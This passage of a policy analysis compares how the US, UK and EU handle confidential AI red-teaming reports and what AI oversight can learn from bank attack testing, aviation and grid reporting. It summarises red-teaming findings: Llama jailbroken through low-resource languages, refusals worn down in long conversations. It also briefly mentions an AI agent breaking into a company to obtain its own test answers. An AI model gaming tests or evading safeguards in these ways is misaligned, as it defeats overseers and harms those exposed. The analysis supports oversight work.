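The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the AI Security Institute because the institute is part of a government department. Some of the Act's exemptions are absolute. Others are subject to a public-interest test, under which officials can withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, officials must release it.

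Section 41 exempts information that the department obtained from someone else in confidence, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. The exemption is absolute, but the public interest still matters because it is a defence to such a lawsuit. The information stays exempt unless the public interest in disclosure is strong enough to justify breaking the confidence.

Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, and Section 24 protects national security. Both are subject to the public-interest test. Section 23 is absolute and covers information that comes from the security services or relates to them. These services include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, so information about joint work between the centre and the institute is very hard to obtain.

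In 2006 the Information Tribunal considered Derry City Council's refusal to release its airport's agreement with Ryanair. It ruled that the council had not "obtained" the agreement from the airline, because the two had negotiated it together. By the same reasoning, notes that institute staff make while attacking Heron probably were not obtained from the developer, except where they repeat its confidential information. Section 41 would protect the developer's report absolutely, but the institute would have to justify keeping much of its own work secret under the public-interest test.

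### European law

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national regulators to respect the confidentiality of the information they collect under the Act. *Recital 167* lists the interests this should protect, including trade secrets, national security, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission's July 2026 regulation applies the same rules to outside experts, so they must delete their copies but have no fixed deadline.

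A separate law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents held by the EU's institutions. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, even if the public has a strong interest in seeing the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

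The EU's courts have read these exceptions differently for different kinds of file. In a 2010 case about subsidies to Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that opening an investigation file would do harm, without examining each document. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company wanted the same presumption for a clinical study report that the European Medicines Agency planned to give to another company. The court refused, holding that a company has to explain how releasing specific passages would harm it.

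A Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice resembles the clinical report in that a company files it routinely to show that its product is acceptably safe. If the AI Office used the report in an investigation, the presumption from the subsidy case might apply. The Commission could also cite Article 78 to argue for secrecy. No court appears to have decided how the two laws interact.

### When a company sees the evidence against it

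Suppose the Commission proposes to fine Heron's developer for inadequate testing. As evidence, it cites a competitor's Model Report, which shows that the competitor retested a similar filter in nine languages. The developer wants to read that report. Articles 8 and 9 of the July 2026 regulation set out what happens:

1. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. Until then, the developer has no access to the file.
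2. On request, the developer gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. It could read that the competitor tested nine languages but probably not how the competitor's filter works.
3. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer has named in advance, can read the whole file without redactions. They cannot be the developer's employees, and they may not pass the contents on to it.
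4. Within a week of getting access, these outsiders can ask the Commission to give the developer a redacted version of another document, or to admit more outsiders. The Commission admits more people only if this is indispensable to the developer's defence.
5. If the competitor objects to such a request, the Commission decides.

The Commission has to weigh the harm to the competitor against the developer's right to defend itself, one document at a time. It should give confidential information to the developer itself only if it finds that the need for disclosure is greater than the harm. It can withhold a document from the developer's outside lawyers only if it finds exceptional circumstances and decides that the harm outweighs the importance of disclosure. If the need and the harm are equal, the outside lawyers can therefore read the information, but the developer can't.

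The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel, so the developer could not see the reviewers' notes on Heron. The developer may use the information it receives only in that case and in related court or administrative proceedings.

One provision treats anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission information for such a case as agreeing that others may get access to it under these rules. A competitor might therefore answer only the questions it has to.

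CCIA Europe objected to much of the March draft, which PPC Land described in detail. The table compares some of CCIA Europe's complaints with the draft and the final text.

| What CCIA Europe objected to | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to answer preliminary findings; it wanted at least four weeks, or two months in complex cases | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| A page limit on the answer, with no waiver | 50 pages, not counting annexes | No change |
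| One week to object before the Commission discloses disputed information | One week | No change |
| Unredacted access for outsiders, which it wanted to limit to those who need to know | Named outside lawyers and experts | Essentially the same |
| No formal way to object to an outside evaluator | None | Companies may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss the evaluator |
| No say in how officials collect real-time data from a model | The Commission decides | The Commission decides but may first invite proposals |
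| Emergency orders against models, which it said went beyond the AI Act | Allowed | Still allowed |

CCIA Europe got three partial concessions. Its objection to the one-week deadline deserved a better response. The Commission can extend deadlines it sets itself, but the regulation fixes this one, so an extension may not be possible. A company with hundreds of disputed documents might object to all of them to be safe, and the Commission would have to answer every objection.

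### One request in three legal systems

Suppose a reporter asks for the full report on Heron and the officials' written review of it. In the United States, assume the government has revived the 2024 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. In Britain, the developer has given the report to the AI Security Institute voluntarily and in confidence. In the EU, the AI Office has received a Model Report with some of the conversations attached.

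**United States.** The Commerce Department has 20 working days to reply to a request, though complicated ones often take much longer. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must generally warn a company and let it object before they release its confidential commercial information. If they still decide to release it, the company can sue to stop them, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Officials would probably withhold the whole report here, because the developer asked for confidential treatment when it submitted it. They could also withhold the review as internal deliberation, except for any final decision, from which they would have to remove the developer's information. The reporter can appeal within the department and then go to court, where the government must prove that the exemptions apply and the judge can read the records in private.

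**United Kingdom.** The institute's parent department also has 20 working days, and can take longer to consider the public interest. It would consult the developer, but the developer could not veto a release. The department would withhold the developer's report under Section 41. It would then check the institute's notes and its review line by line, applying the public-interest test to commercial harm and national security. Officials could argue that developers cooperate by choice and would stop if the notes came out. That is a serious reason to withhold the working attacks, but a poor reason to withhold how many days the testers had. The reporter can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

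**European Union.** The Commission has 15 working days to answer the request, which it can extend by another 15. It must usually consult the developer. It would refuse to release the successful conversations on public security grounds and the filter's design on commercial grounds, but it has to consider releasing the rest. If the reporter disagrees, she can ask the Commission to reconsider. After a second refusal, she can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but cannot force a release.

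| Would the reporter get it? | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 successful conversations | No | No | No |
| How the filter works | No | No | No |
| The unfixed gap for business customers | No | No | No |
| The number of attempts in the retest | No | Only if the public interest justifies breaking a confidence | Probably, if there is no open investigation |
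| The officials' review | Only a final decision, without the developer's information | Parts of it, perhaps | Parts of it, perhaps, once the Commission has reached a decision |

These predictions depend on how good the analogies behind them are, since no court in any of the three places seems to have ruled on a request for a red-teaming report. The first three rows are fairly safe, because several exemptions overlap and a judge would have to reject all of them to order disclosure. A legal duty to submit reports therefore adds little risk of lawful publication if the law promises confidentiality. A developer could publish the number of attempts without harm, yet governments in two of the three places could refuse to give it to a reporter.

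### Companies that claim too much

A developer has a strong incentive to mark its whole report as a trade secret, since a blanket claim costs nothing and a selective one takes lawyers many hours. American law encourages this, because a single request for confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act can cover the harmless pages along with the dangerous ones.

Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that the AI Act has a similar fault. Article 78 holds officials to a standard of strict necessity that it does not define, while a company can claim secrecy with little evidence and delay an investigation. He would make companies prove specific harm within 30 days, and if they failed, regulators would automatically get the information in a secure setting.

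Part of this worry now looks exaggerated. Article 78 limits what officials may ask for, but it does not entitle a company to withhold what they have properly demanded, and refusing can lead to a fine. The July 2026 regulation, published a year after Gauci wrote, also lets the Commission make companies justify each confidentiality claim. But that power applies only in proceedings that could end in a fine. A company can still claim too much confidentiality in its routine Model Reports, and officials who want to publish a fact from one may face a long dispute.

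The EU's highest court has already limited trade secrecy claims in another field. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the credit agency would not properly explain how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice ruled that trade secrecy does not automatically justify refusing to explain, and that a regulator or court, rather than the company, must weigh the competing interests. The case concerned a person's rights under data protection law, so it does not directly settle what the public may learn about a model, but it suggests that the court would be unlikely to accept a developer's claim that every page is confidential.

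### Reviewers whom nobody can check

A second drawback of confidential review is that the public can't tell whether a review was thorough, careless, or never done. If the AI Office missed the gap in Heron's filter, its notes would be secret for the same reasons as the report.

In the United States, officials have also cut back what they publish. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details of its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. In June, administration officials told CAISI, the testing institute, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the president's new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among them.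 His office also refused Protect Democracy's request. The instruction covers all of CAISI's assessments, including harmless ones, though some of its findings may well have become too dangerous to publish.

### The red-teaming study that never came out

An earlier case shows how a government can withhold a report without relying on a secrecy law. In October 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers spent two days attacking four companies' products, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar software. They found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 investigation by WIRED magazine.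 Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

The participants wrote a report that the government never published. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms this and places it in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so the claim about motive comes only from unnamed sources.

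The organisers later described the exercise at a conference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) still calls their partner "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" and does not name the four companies. It reports that the testers came from the 30 highest scorers (WIRED's figure was about 40) in an online contest with 457 participants. It also reports that a second aim was to find out how useful NIST's own list of AI risks was as a guide for testers. According to The Decoder, some of the list's categories were too vague to use.

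That second finding is the most troubling one to lose. It concerned the government's own guidance, so it contained no company's secrets and would not have helped an attacker. The findings about languages could also have been released without the prompts. Other developers would then have learned to test their safeguards in languages other than English, which Heron's specialists failed to do.

A FOIA request might not have produced much of the report. Officials could have called the unpublished report a draft and withheld it under Exemption 5, as the wildlife agencies did with their opinions. Exemption 4 might also have covered some passages because companies took part voluntarily. The public eventually learned about the study because participants talked to a reporter.

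### Publishing a version without the secrets

The simplest remedy is to require companies to submit two versions of each report, one complete and one that the department can publish. The European regulation already lets the Commission demand this in proceedings that could lead to a fine. Extending the practice to routine reports would take some of the companies' lawyers' time, but much of the work of answering a freedom-of-information request would be done in advance.

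In Heron's case, the public version could give the number of attempts, the version tested and the language of the retest, with the note "one unfixed limitation, details withheld until repaired". That note might still make attackers look harder, so the department should be able to delay it for a few weeks, but not indefinitely, since that would defeat the purpose of publishing it.

The public also needs a version of the officials' conclusions. Uuk criticised the Commission's draft for containing nothing on publishing evaluation results, and said that Article 9 served the companies' interests instead of informing the public. He proposed that the Commission publish a redacted summary after each evaluation and let independent researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation requires neither. The Commission can still publish summaries voluntarily, but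 a legal duty would make it harder to withhold embarrassing ones.

### Annual reports

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both yearly reports go to the legislature and the governor, and may not contain anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

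An annual report can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it shows little about the quality of the reviews. The duty covers only incidents, so the office could leave every quarterly risk summary unread without having to mention this in its annual report. Anonymity also offers little protection when so few companies are involved. If one of five large developers reports an incident, each of the other four can rule itself out, and press coverage may then reveal which company it was.

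Officials sometimes keep a company's name secret even after a case is over, a practice that American electricity regulators have argued about for years. A department that reviews AI reports could name a company once the company has fixed the problem. The department could also say how many of its questions led to a change in a model or a report, which would show whether the reviews have any effect.

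### Checking the department from outside

An auditor with the right clearances can examine confidential reviews without publishing them. Most governments have a suitable auditor, such as an inspector general or an audit office that reports to the legislature. The auditor would independently review a sample of reports and compare its own conclusions with the department's.

The sample need not be large. In the earlier example, a department receives 60 reports a year. Suppose its reviewers missed something serious in six of them. If the auditor picked 20 reports at random, the chance of picking none of those six is

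(40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) × (37/57) × (36/56) × (35/55) ≈ 0.08.

The auditor would therefore have about a 92% chance of including at least one badly reviewed report. At 150 hours per report, the audit would take 3,000 hours, or two people's work for a year. The auditor would still have to spot the mistake, which requires the same scarce experts the department needs. It could borrow them from a testing institute in an allied country, subject to the limits on sharing confidential information.

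The auditor can then publish a finding such as "we agreed with the department in 17 of 20 cases" and give the reasons in general terms. An auditor who answers to the legislature would be freer to say this than one hired by the department. Legislators should also be able to read some of the reports in private, since a committee that has seen none of them cannot tell whether the auditor's account is reasonable.

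### Whistleblowers

People who work for a developer sometimes know what its red-teaming report leaves out. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's online tool for them. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider can report violations in any EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

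The specialists who tested Heron could use this tool to tell officials about the 20 English-only attempts. They might be unprotected in California. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude outside testers.

Heron's business customers can also complain to the AI Office, because the law lets companies that build on a model report its provider. These complaints are not anonymous, and a customer that depends on Heron may fear higher prices or losing access if Heron finds out who complained. Uuk asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default. The final regulation has no such rule, but complainants can request confidentiality under Article 9, like anyone else who submits documents.

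All these channels are for complaints about companies, so an official whose superiors ignored her warning about Heron would need a different one. In the United States, federal employees can take concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, and the law protects them from retaliation if they follow the rules. But the Defense Production Act's criminal penalty might deter an official who is unsure whether a committee is allowed to read a report. A law that requires full reports should state explicitly that its secrecy clause does not stop officials from showing a report, or their own review of it, to the auditor and the relevant committee.

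## Reporting regimes in banking, cybersecurity and other industries

Governments have collected confidential accounts of other industries' weaknesses for decades. In Europe, large banks hire people to attack their systems while officials follow the test. In the United States, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, electricity companies report their own breaches of security rules, and a 2022 law is meant to make companies report cyberattacks. These regimes differ in what people submit, who reads it, whether officials can use it to punish the sender, and what the public learns. The bank tests are the closest to AI red teaming, because skilled people deliberately attack a working system and record what they find.

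### Attack tests on European banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required important financial companies to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least once every three years. Testers attack the company's live systems using the methods of real criminals or foreign spies, and the staff who defend those systems don't know that it is a test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover the most important banks, central clearing houses and securities depositories, along with payment companies, exchanges and insurers above certain sizes. An authority can excuse a company whose risks do not justify a test.

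The rules follow TIBER-EU, a handbook that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The ECB is also the authority for the largest banks in the euro area, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how it oversees their tests. A test goes through these steps:

1. The authority notifies the bank and appoints a test manager and at least one deputy. The bank chooses a code name and a small control team, who will be almost the only staff to know about the test. It has three months to send a project plan.
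2. Within six months of the notification, the bank sends a scope document. This lists all its critical functions, such as making payments, and explains why the test will include or leave out each one. It also names the systems behind them and the "flags", the targets that the testers will try to reach. The bank's management and the authority both have to approve it.
3. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how, which usually takes about four weeks. The bank picks at least three scenarios, and the authority approves the resulting report.
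4. The testers write an attack plan, get it approved, and attack for at least 12 weeks. They report their progress to the control team and the test manager every week.
5. Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers deliver their report. The defenders, who by now know about the test, have until the tenth week to write their own. By then both sides must also have replayed the attack and worked together on the weaknesses it exposed.
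6. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to send a summary and a plan for fixing the problems. For each finding, the plan describes the weakness, its cause, the repair, when the bank expects to finish, who is responsible, and the risk of doing nothing.
7. The authority issues an attestation, which confirms that the bank ran the test properly.

Bank testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, so they can still test the defences further in. Their report has to list every leg-up, so readers know which successes the testers had help with. AI developers give testers similar help when they switch off a model's safeguards.

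A bank that used all the time allowed would take about 26 weeks to set the scope, four to study attackers, 12 to carry out the attack, ten to write the reports and eight to plan the fixes. That makes about 60 weeks, not counting the time the authority takes for approvals.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats the test as a way for the bank to learn, with no pass or fail, so the attestation does not mean that the bank is secure. The authority can still refuse an attestation if the bank breaks the rules, for example by letting its defenders find out about the test. It can also stop a test and make the bank repeat it.

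### Which documents the authority receives

DORA itself requires the bank to provide only a summary of the findings, the fixing plan and proof that it followed the rules. The Commission's regulation also requires the bank to give the authority's test managers the testers' report. The test managers can ask for a version without sensitive information, meaning anything that an attacker could readily use, along with intellectual property, confidential business data and personal data. The regulation gives the bank no right to remove this information unless the test managers ask.

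The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) adds a third option. The bank keeps the report and shares it with the test manager, who must at least be allowed to read all of it at the bank.

| Document | What the authority gets |
|---|---|
| Scope document, study of likely attackers, attack plan | The full documents, which it has to approve |
| Testers' report | The full report, or a version without sensitive information if it prefers; at minimum, a full reading at the bank |
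| Defenders' report | The full report, or a version without sensitive information if it prefers |
| Summary of findings | A summary for approval, without sensitive information if it prefers |
| Fixing plan | The plan for every finding; TIBER-EU lets the test manager ask for a version without sensitive information |

When authorities from other EU countries observe a test, they receive the scope document, the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation, but not the testers' report.

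*Closure phase*, a chapter from an earlier version of TIBER-EU, reserves the detailed technical findings for the bank. The bank had to give the authority a summary without them, and officials could review the details if they thought it necessary. European officials now receive the full report by default but can choose to receive less.

The testers' report is similar to a full red-teaming report on an AI model. It covers failed and successful attacks, departures from the plan, and the seriousness and cause of each weakness. In its guidance, the ECB also asks testers how skilled an attacker needed to be. For example, testers who imitated a foreign government may have found that an average hacker with ready-made tools would have succeeded. Testers can also describe what they would have done with more time. An official reading about Heron, the invented model, would want both pieces of information,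 because the specialists had only ten days and disagreed about the severity.

The testers refer to the bank only by a code name in the report. They restrict access to copies and keep a register of who has received each one.

### Whether supervisors can use the results

The Commission's regulation does not promise a bank immunity for what a test reveals, but it strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, so that the bank can be open with them. Afterwards, the bank's ordinary supervisors assess the results and follow up on the plan for fixing the problems. The ECB's framework urges them to do this "in the appropriate spirit", since a test is only a snapshot.

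Britain separates the roles less. The Bank of England and the country's other financial regulators run its programme, CBEST, which dates from 2014. The Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes teams of cyber specialists and supervisors who follow a test together and use it to assess the company's security. The company must send its documents unredacted "unless otherwise required". Regulators can also request a test after an incident to check that the company has repaired the damage.

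British supervisors therefore see more and can act sooner, but companies have more reason to worry about what supervisors will think. Companies have kept taking part in CBEST for over a decade, though they can hardly refuse a request from their regulator.

### What the public learns from bank tests

Neither Europe nor Britain publishes the results of individual tests. Officials combine the findings of several tests and leave out the names. In Britain, the combined findings used to go only to the industry. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), for example, was a letter to the managers responsible for cybersecurity. *Cyber focus* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the regulators first released the findings more widely in 2023.

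The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments and describes common weaknesses in five areas: infrastructure and data, control of logins, detection of attacks, network design, and staff awareness. Some companies had not installed security updates, some had staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some had helpdesks that did not check who was calling. The regulators identified 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. For each stage of an attack, they describe typical methods and suggest defences.

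The regulators do not say how many attempts failed or how many of the 13 companies had each weakness, such as problems with passwords. Publishing those counts would not identify anyone. Many system cards for AI models also omit such counts.

It is hard to tell how much the programme has improved security. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that basic gaps persist, especially in installing updates and controlling logins. Companies may not be learning from one another's results, or the gaps may keep appearing because regulators test different companies in different years and skilled testers with months to spare nearly always find something. To settle this, regulators would have to publish the same companies' results from successive tests. The EU's rules are too new to have a record, since the Commission published them in June 2025 and a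 test takes about a year.

### What AI regulators could take from bank tests

The most useful idea is for officials to approve the scope before the test begins. Heron's developer would have had to list every way of reaching the model, including through business customers' own software, and explain why the specialists would not test that route. An official could have raised the problem before the ten days started. Approving the scope first also removes the incentive to shorten a report by testing less, since the law sets a minimum length for the attack and the authority has agreed what it will cover.

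AI red teams rarely write about how they plan before an attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which described the planning that cybersecurity testers do at this stage.

The fixing plan would also transfer well to AI. For Heron, it would name the person responsible for extending the filter to business customers and give a completion date, which officials could check without understanding the filter.

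The choice between taking a copy and reading on site would also carry over to AI red-teaming reports. A department could take the full report if it could store it securely, and otherwise read the most sensitive parts at the company. Either way, the company would not decide what officials see.

Several features of bank testing would not work for AI without changes:

- Banks test mostly against known attackers. At most one scenario in a test may rest on an imagined future threat. AI testers also have to look for dangers that have no history. Before July 2026, a study of likely attackers would probably not have included an AI agent that breaks into another company to get the answers to its own test.
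- Banks can usually repair what testers find, often with a small change to their software. Many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends recording the general weakness separately from each way of exploiting it. Heron's fixing plan could then close the gap for business customers within 30 days and leave open the wider problem that long conversations wear down the model's refusals.
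- A bank that ignores a weakness may lose its own money. If a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the damage, so the developer has less reason to hurry.
- Europe has enough banks to hide one company's results among the others, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

The 60 weeks are another obstacle, because a developer may release several models in that time. A department could approve a standing scope for each developer once a year and have the company apply it to every new model. This would also save officials time. A test manager who spent one day a week on a test for 60 weeks would work 480 hours on it, compared with the 150 hours assumed earlier for reviewing a report.

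An AI rule would also need to start with lower requirements for testers. The EU requires outside testers to have a manager with five years' experience, two colleagues with two years each, and five references from earlier work. Few AI red teams could meet that standard today. The regulation allows exceptions if the company takes and records steps to reduce the extra risk, and an AI rule would need the same flexibility for several years.

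### Cyberattacks on American companies

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in fields such as energy, health care and finance to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. It estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

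The Act bars governments from using information they obtained solely from a company's report to regulate or punish that company, unless the agency involved lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Governments can use the information to warn other companies, respond to threats, prosecute the attackers and inform new cybersecurity rules.

Reports filed under CIRCIA are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and nobody can use them as evidence in a lawsuit. A similar clause in an AI law would stop the hospital in the earlier example from getting the developer's copy of the Heron report. CIRCIA protects only the report and documents the company wrote solely to prepare it, so under a similar clause the hospital could still get the ordinary records of the tests.

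A company that fails to report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and, if it does not answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. CISA may share information it obtains by subpoena with regulators or prosecutors. This gives an honest company a good reason to report before CISA asks.

The public will get quarterly summaries with the names removed. It is too early to say whether companies will report fully under the Act.

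Under an older programme, created by a 2002 law, companies can voluntarily send the government "protected critical infrastructure information", such as an assessment of a power station's weak points. Officials cannot release it to the public or use it for regulation, and courts cannot use it in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without permission can go to prison for up to a year.

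Few companies used the programme at first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that the programme had received only about 290 submissions in its first two years. Companies doubted that the government would keep their information safe, feared that officials would use it against them despite the law's protections, and had little to gain by submitting it.

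AI developers have stronger reasons to cooperate because governments buy their products and can restrict them, but volunteers in the 2026 American review scheme may have the same doubts.

The ban on regulatory use would work badly for red-teaming reports. If the department learned about Heron's gap only from the developer's report, it could not order the developer to close it. CISA mostly needs reports to warn other possible victims, whereas an AI department may have to deal with the company that created the danger. A better compromise would bar fines for weaknesses that a company reports honestly but still let officials order repairs.

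### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly survived. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

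The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has expertise in flight but no power to punish pilots, took over the programme in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong in their own words. At least two NASA analysts read each report. They may contact the sender with questions before removing the name and other identifying details. NASA stamps the date on the slip with the sender's name and returns it as proof of the report. Analysts warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards, and NASA puts anonymous accounts in a searchable public database.

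The FAA will not use these reports to punish anyone, except in the case of accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. It can still learn of a mistake from another source and record a violation, but it will waive the penalty if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot is unfit to fly;
- the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years;
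- she sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received about two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume is good evidence that people trust the system, though they also have an incentive to report because doing so takes little effort and can spare them a penalty. People choose what to report, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often mistakes happen, and no one can measure how many crashes the warnings have prevented.

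A similar channel could work for individuals in AI. Besides the AI Office's whistleblower tool, outside testers and company engineers could send concerns to a testing institute that cannot issue fines. The institute could ask questions, look for patterns and test other models for the reported weakness.

NASA's reporting system for pilots would not work as well for companies' own reports. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but an account of Heron's filter would identify its developer to anyone who knew the product. The waiver also covers only accidental mistakes, and a developer that releases a model with a weakness described in its own report has chosen to do so. Pilots who report mistakes are usually at risk from the danger too, which gives them a reason to want it fixed.

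### Electricity companies and the names of violators

American electricity companies must follow security standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC and reviews its penalties. Companies report most violations themselves. Unlike pilots, they get no immunity for reporting, but a company that reports and cooperates can expect a smaller penalty. The maximum penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day.

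For years, NERC published an account of each penalty without naming the company, which it called an "Unidentified Registered Entity". In 2018 it announced a $2.7 million penalty for a company whose contractor had left records of more than 30,000 pieces of equipment exposed on the internet. After a freedom-of-information request, FERC revealed that the company was Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves much of California. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, and reporters soon identified the company as Duke Energy.

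Michael Mabee, a private citizen who campaigns on grid security, then asked for the companies' names in many older cases. He argued that customers and local officials could not pressure companies they could not identify. The companies replied that publishing a name alongside a list of violations would show attackers where to look.

In August 2019, staff at FERC and NERC proposed a compromise: publish each violator's name, the standards it broke and the size of the penalty, but keep the details secret. Most of the companies that commented objected. In September 2020 the staff dropped the proposal and decided to treat the entire filings as confidential, so the public lost access even to the anonymous accounts.

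The dispute reduced openness, even though the campaigners won several of their requests. Regulators had published detailed accounts on the assumption that nobody could match them to a company. Once names began to come out, those accounts looked dangerous, and officials chose secrecy. An AI department that published anonymous findings would be in an even weaker position.

A department could avoid this by committing in advance to name each company once it has fixed the problem. The electricity regulators made no such commitment, so each request led to a new argument about whether the company was still vulnerable.

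The punishments themselves seem to have harmed reporting less. Companies kept reporting their violations, probably because NERC also audits them and would treat a hidden violation more harshly. Electricity companies also know what the rules require. AI developers are subject to few detailed standards, so an official would find it harder to tell a reportable violation from an ordinary imperfection, and fines for reported weaknesses would be less predictable.

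### Design choices and their effects

The table lists the main choices in these regimes. Where a regime has no useful record yet, the estimate of the likely effect on AI reporting is based only on argument.

| Design choice | Where | Observed effect | What to expect with AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials approve the scope before the test | EU bank tests | No published results yet | Fewer untested routes like Heron's business customers, but slower testing |
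| Officials choose between a full copy, a censored copy and reading on site | EU bank tests | Officials can get the full report by default, where an earlier version offered a summary | Less to steal, without letting the developer decide what officials see |
| Supervisors use the test results directly | British bank tests | Companies still take part, but regulators can insist | Faster action, and perhaps more guarded reports |
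| Publication of combined findings without names | British bank tests | Useful advice, but outsiders cannot tell whether companies improve | Developers easy to identify |
| Secrecy without a duty to report | American infrastructure information | About 290 submissions in two years | Companies with the worst findings may stay away |
| A duty to report, with limits on regulatory use | CIRCIA | Too little experience | Franker reports, but no order to fix a weakness known only from the report |
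| Reports go to a body that cannot punish, and the regulator waives some penalties | Aviation | Roughly 100,000 reports a year | Useful for testers and employees, less so for companies |
| Penalties for self-reported violations, reduced for cooperation | American electricity | Companies still report most violations themselves | Depends on clear standards and a real chance of discovery |
| Anonymous accounts with no date for naming the company | American electricity | Requests revealed names, and regulators then stopped publishing the accounts | The same dispute, probably sooner |
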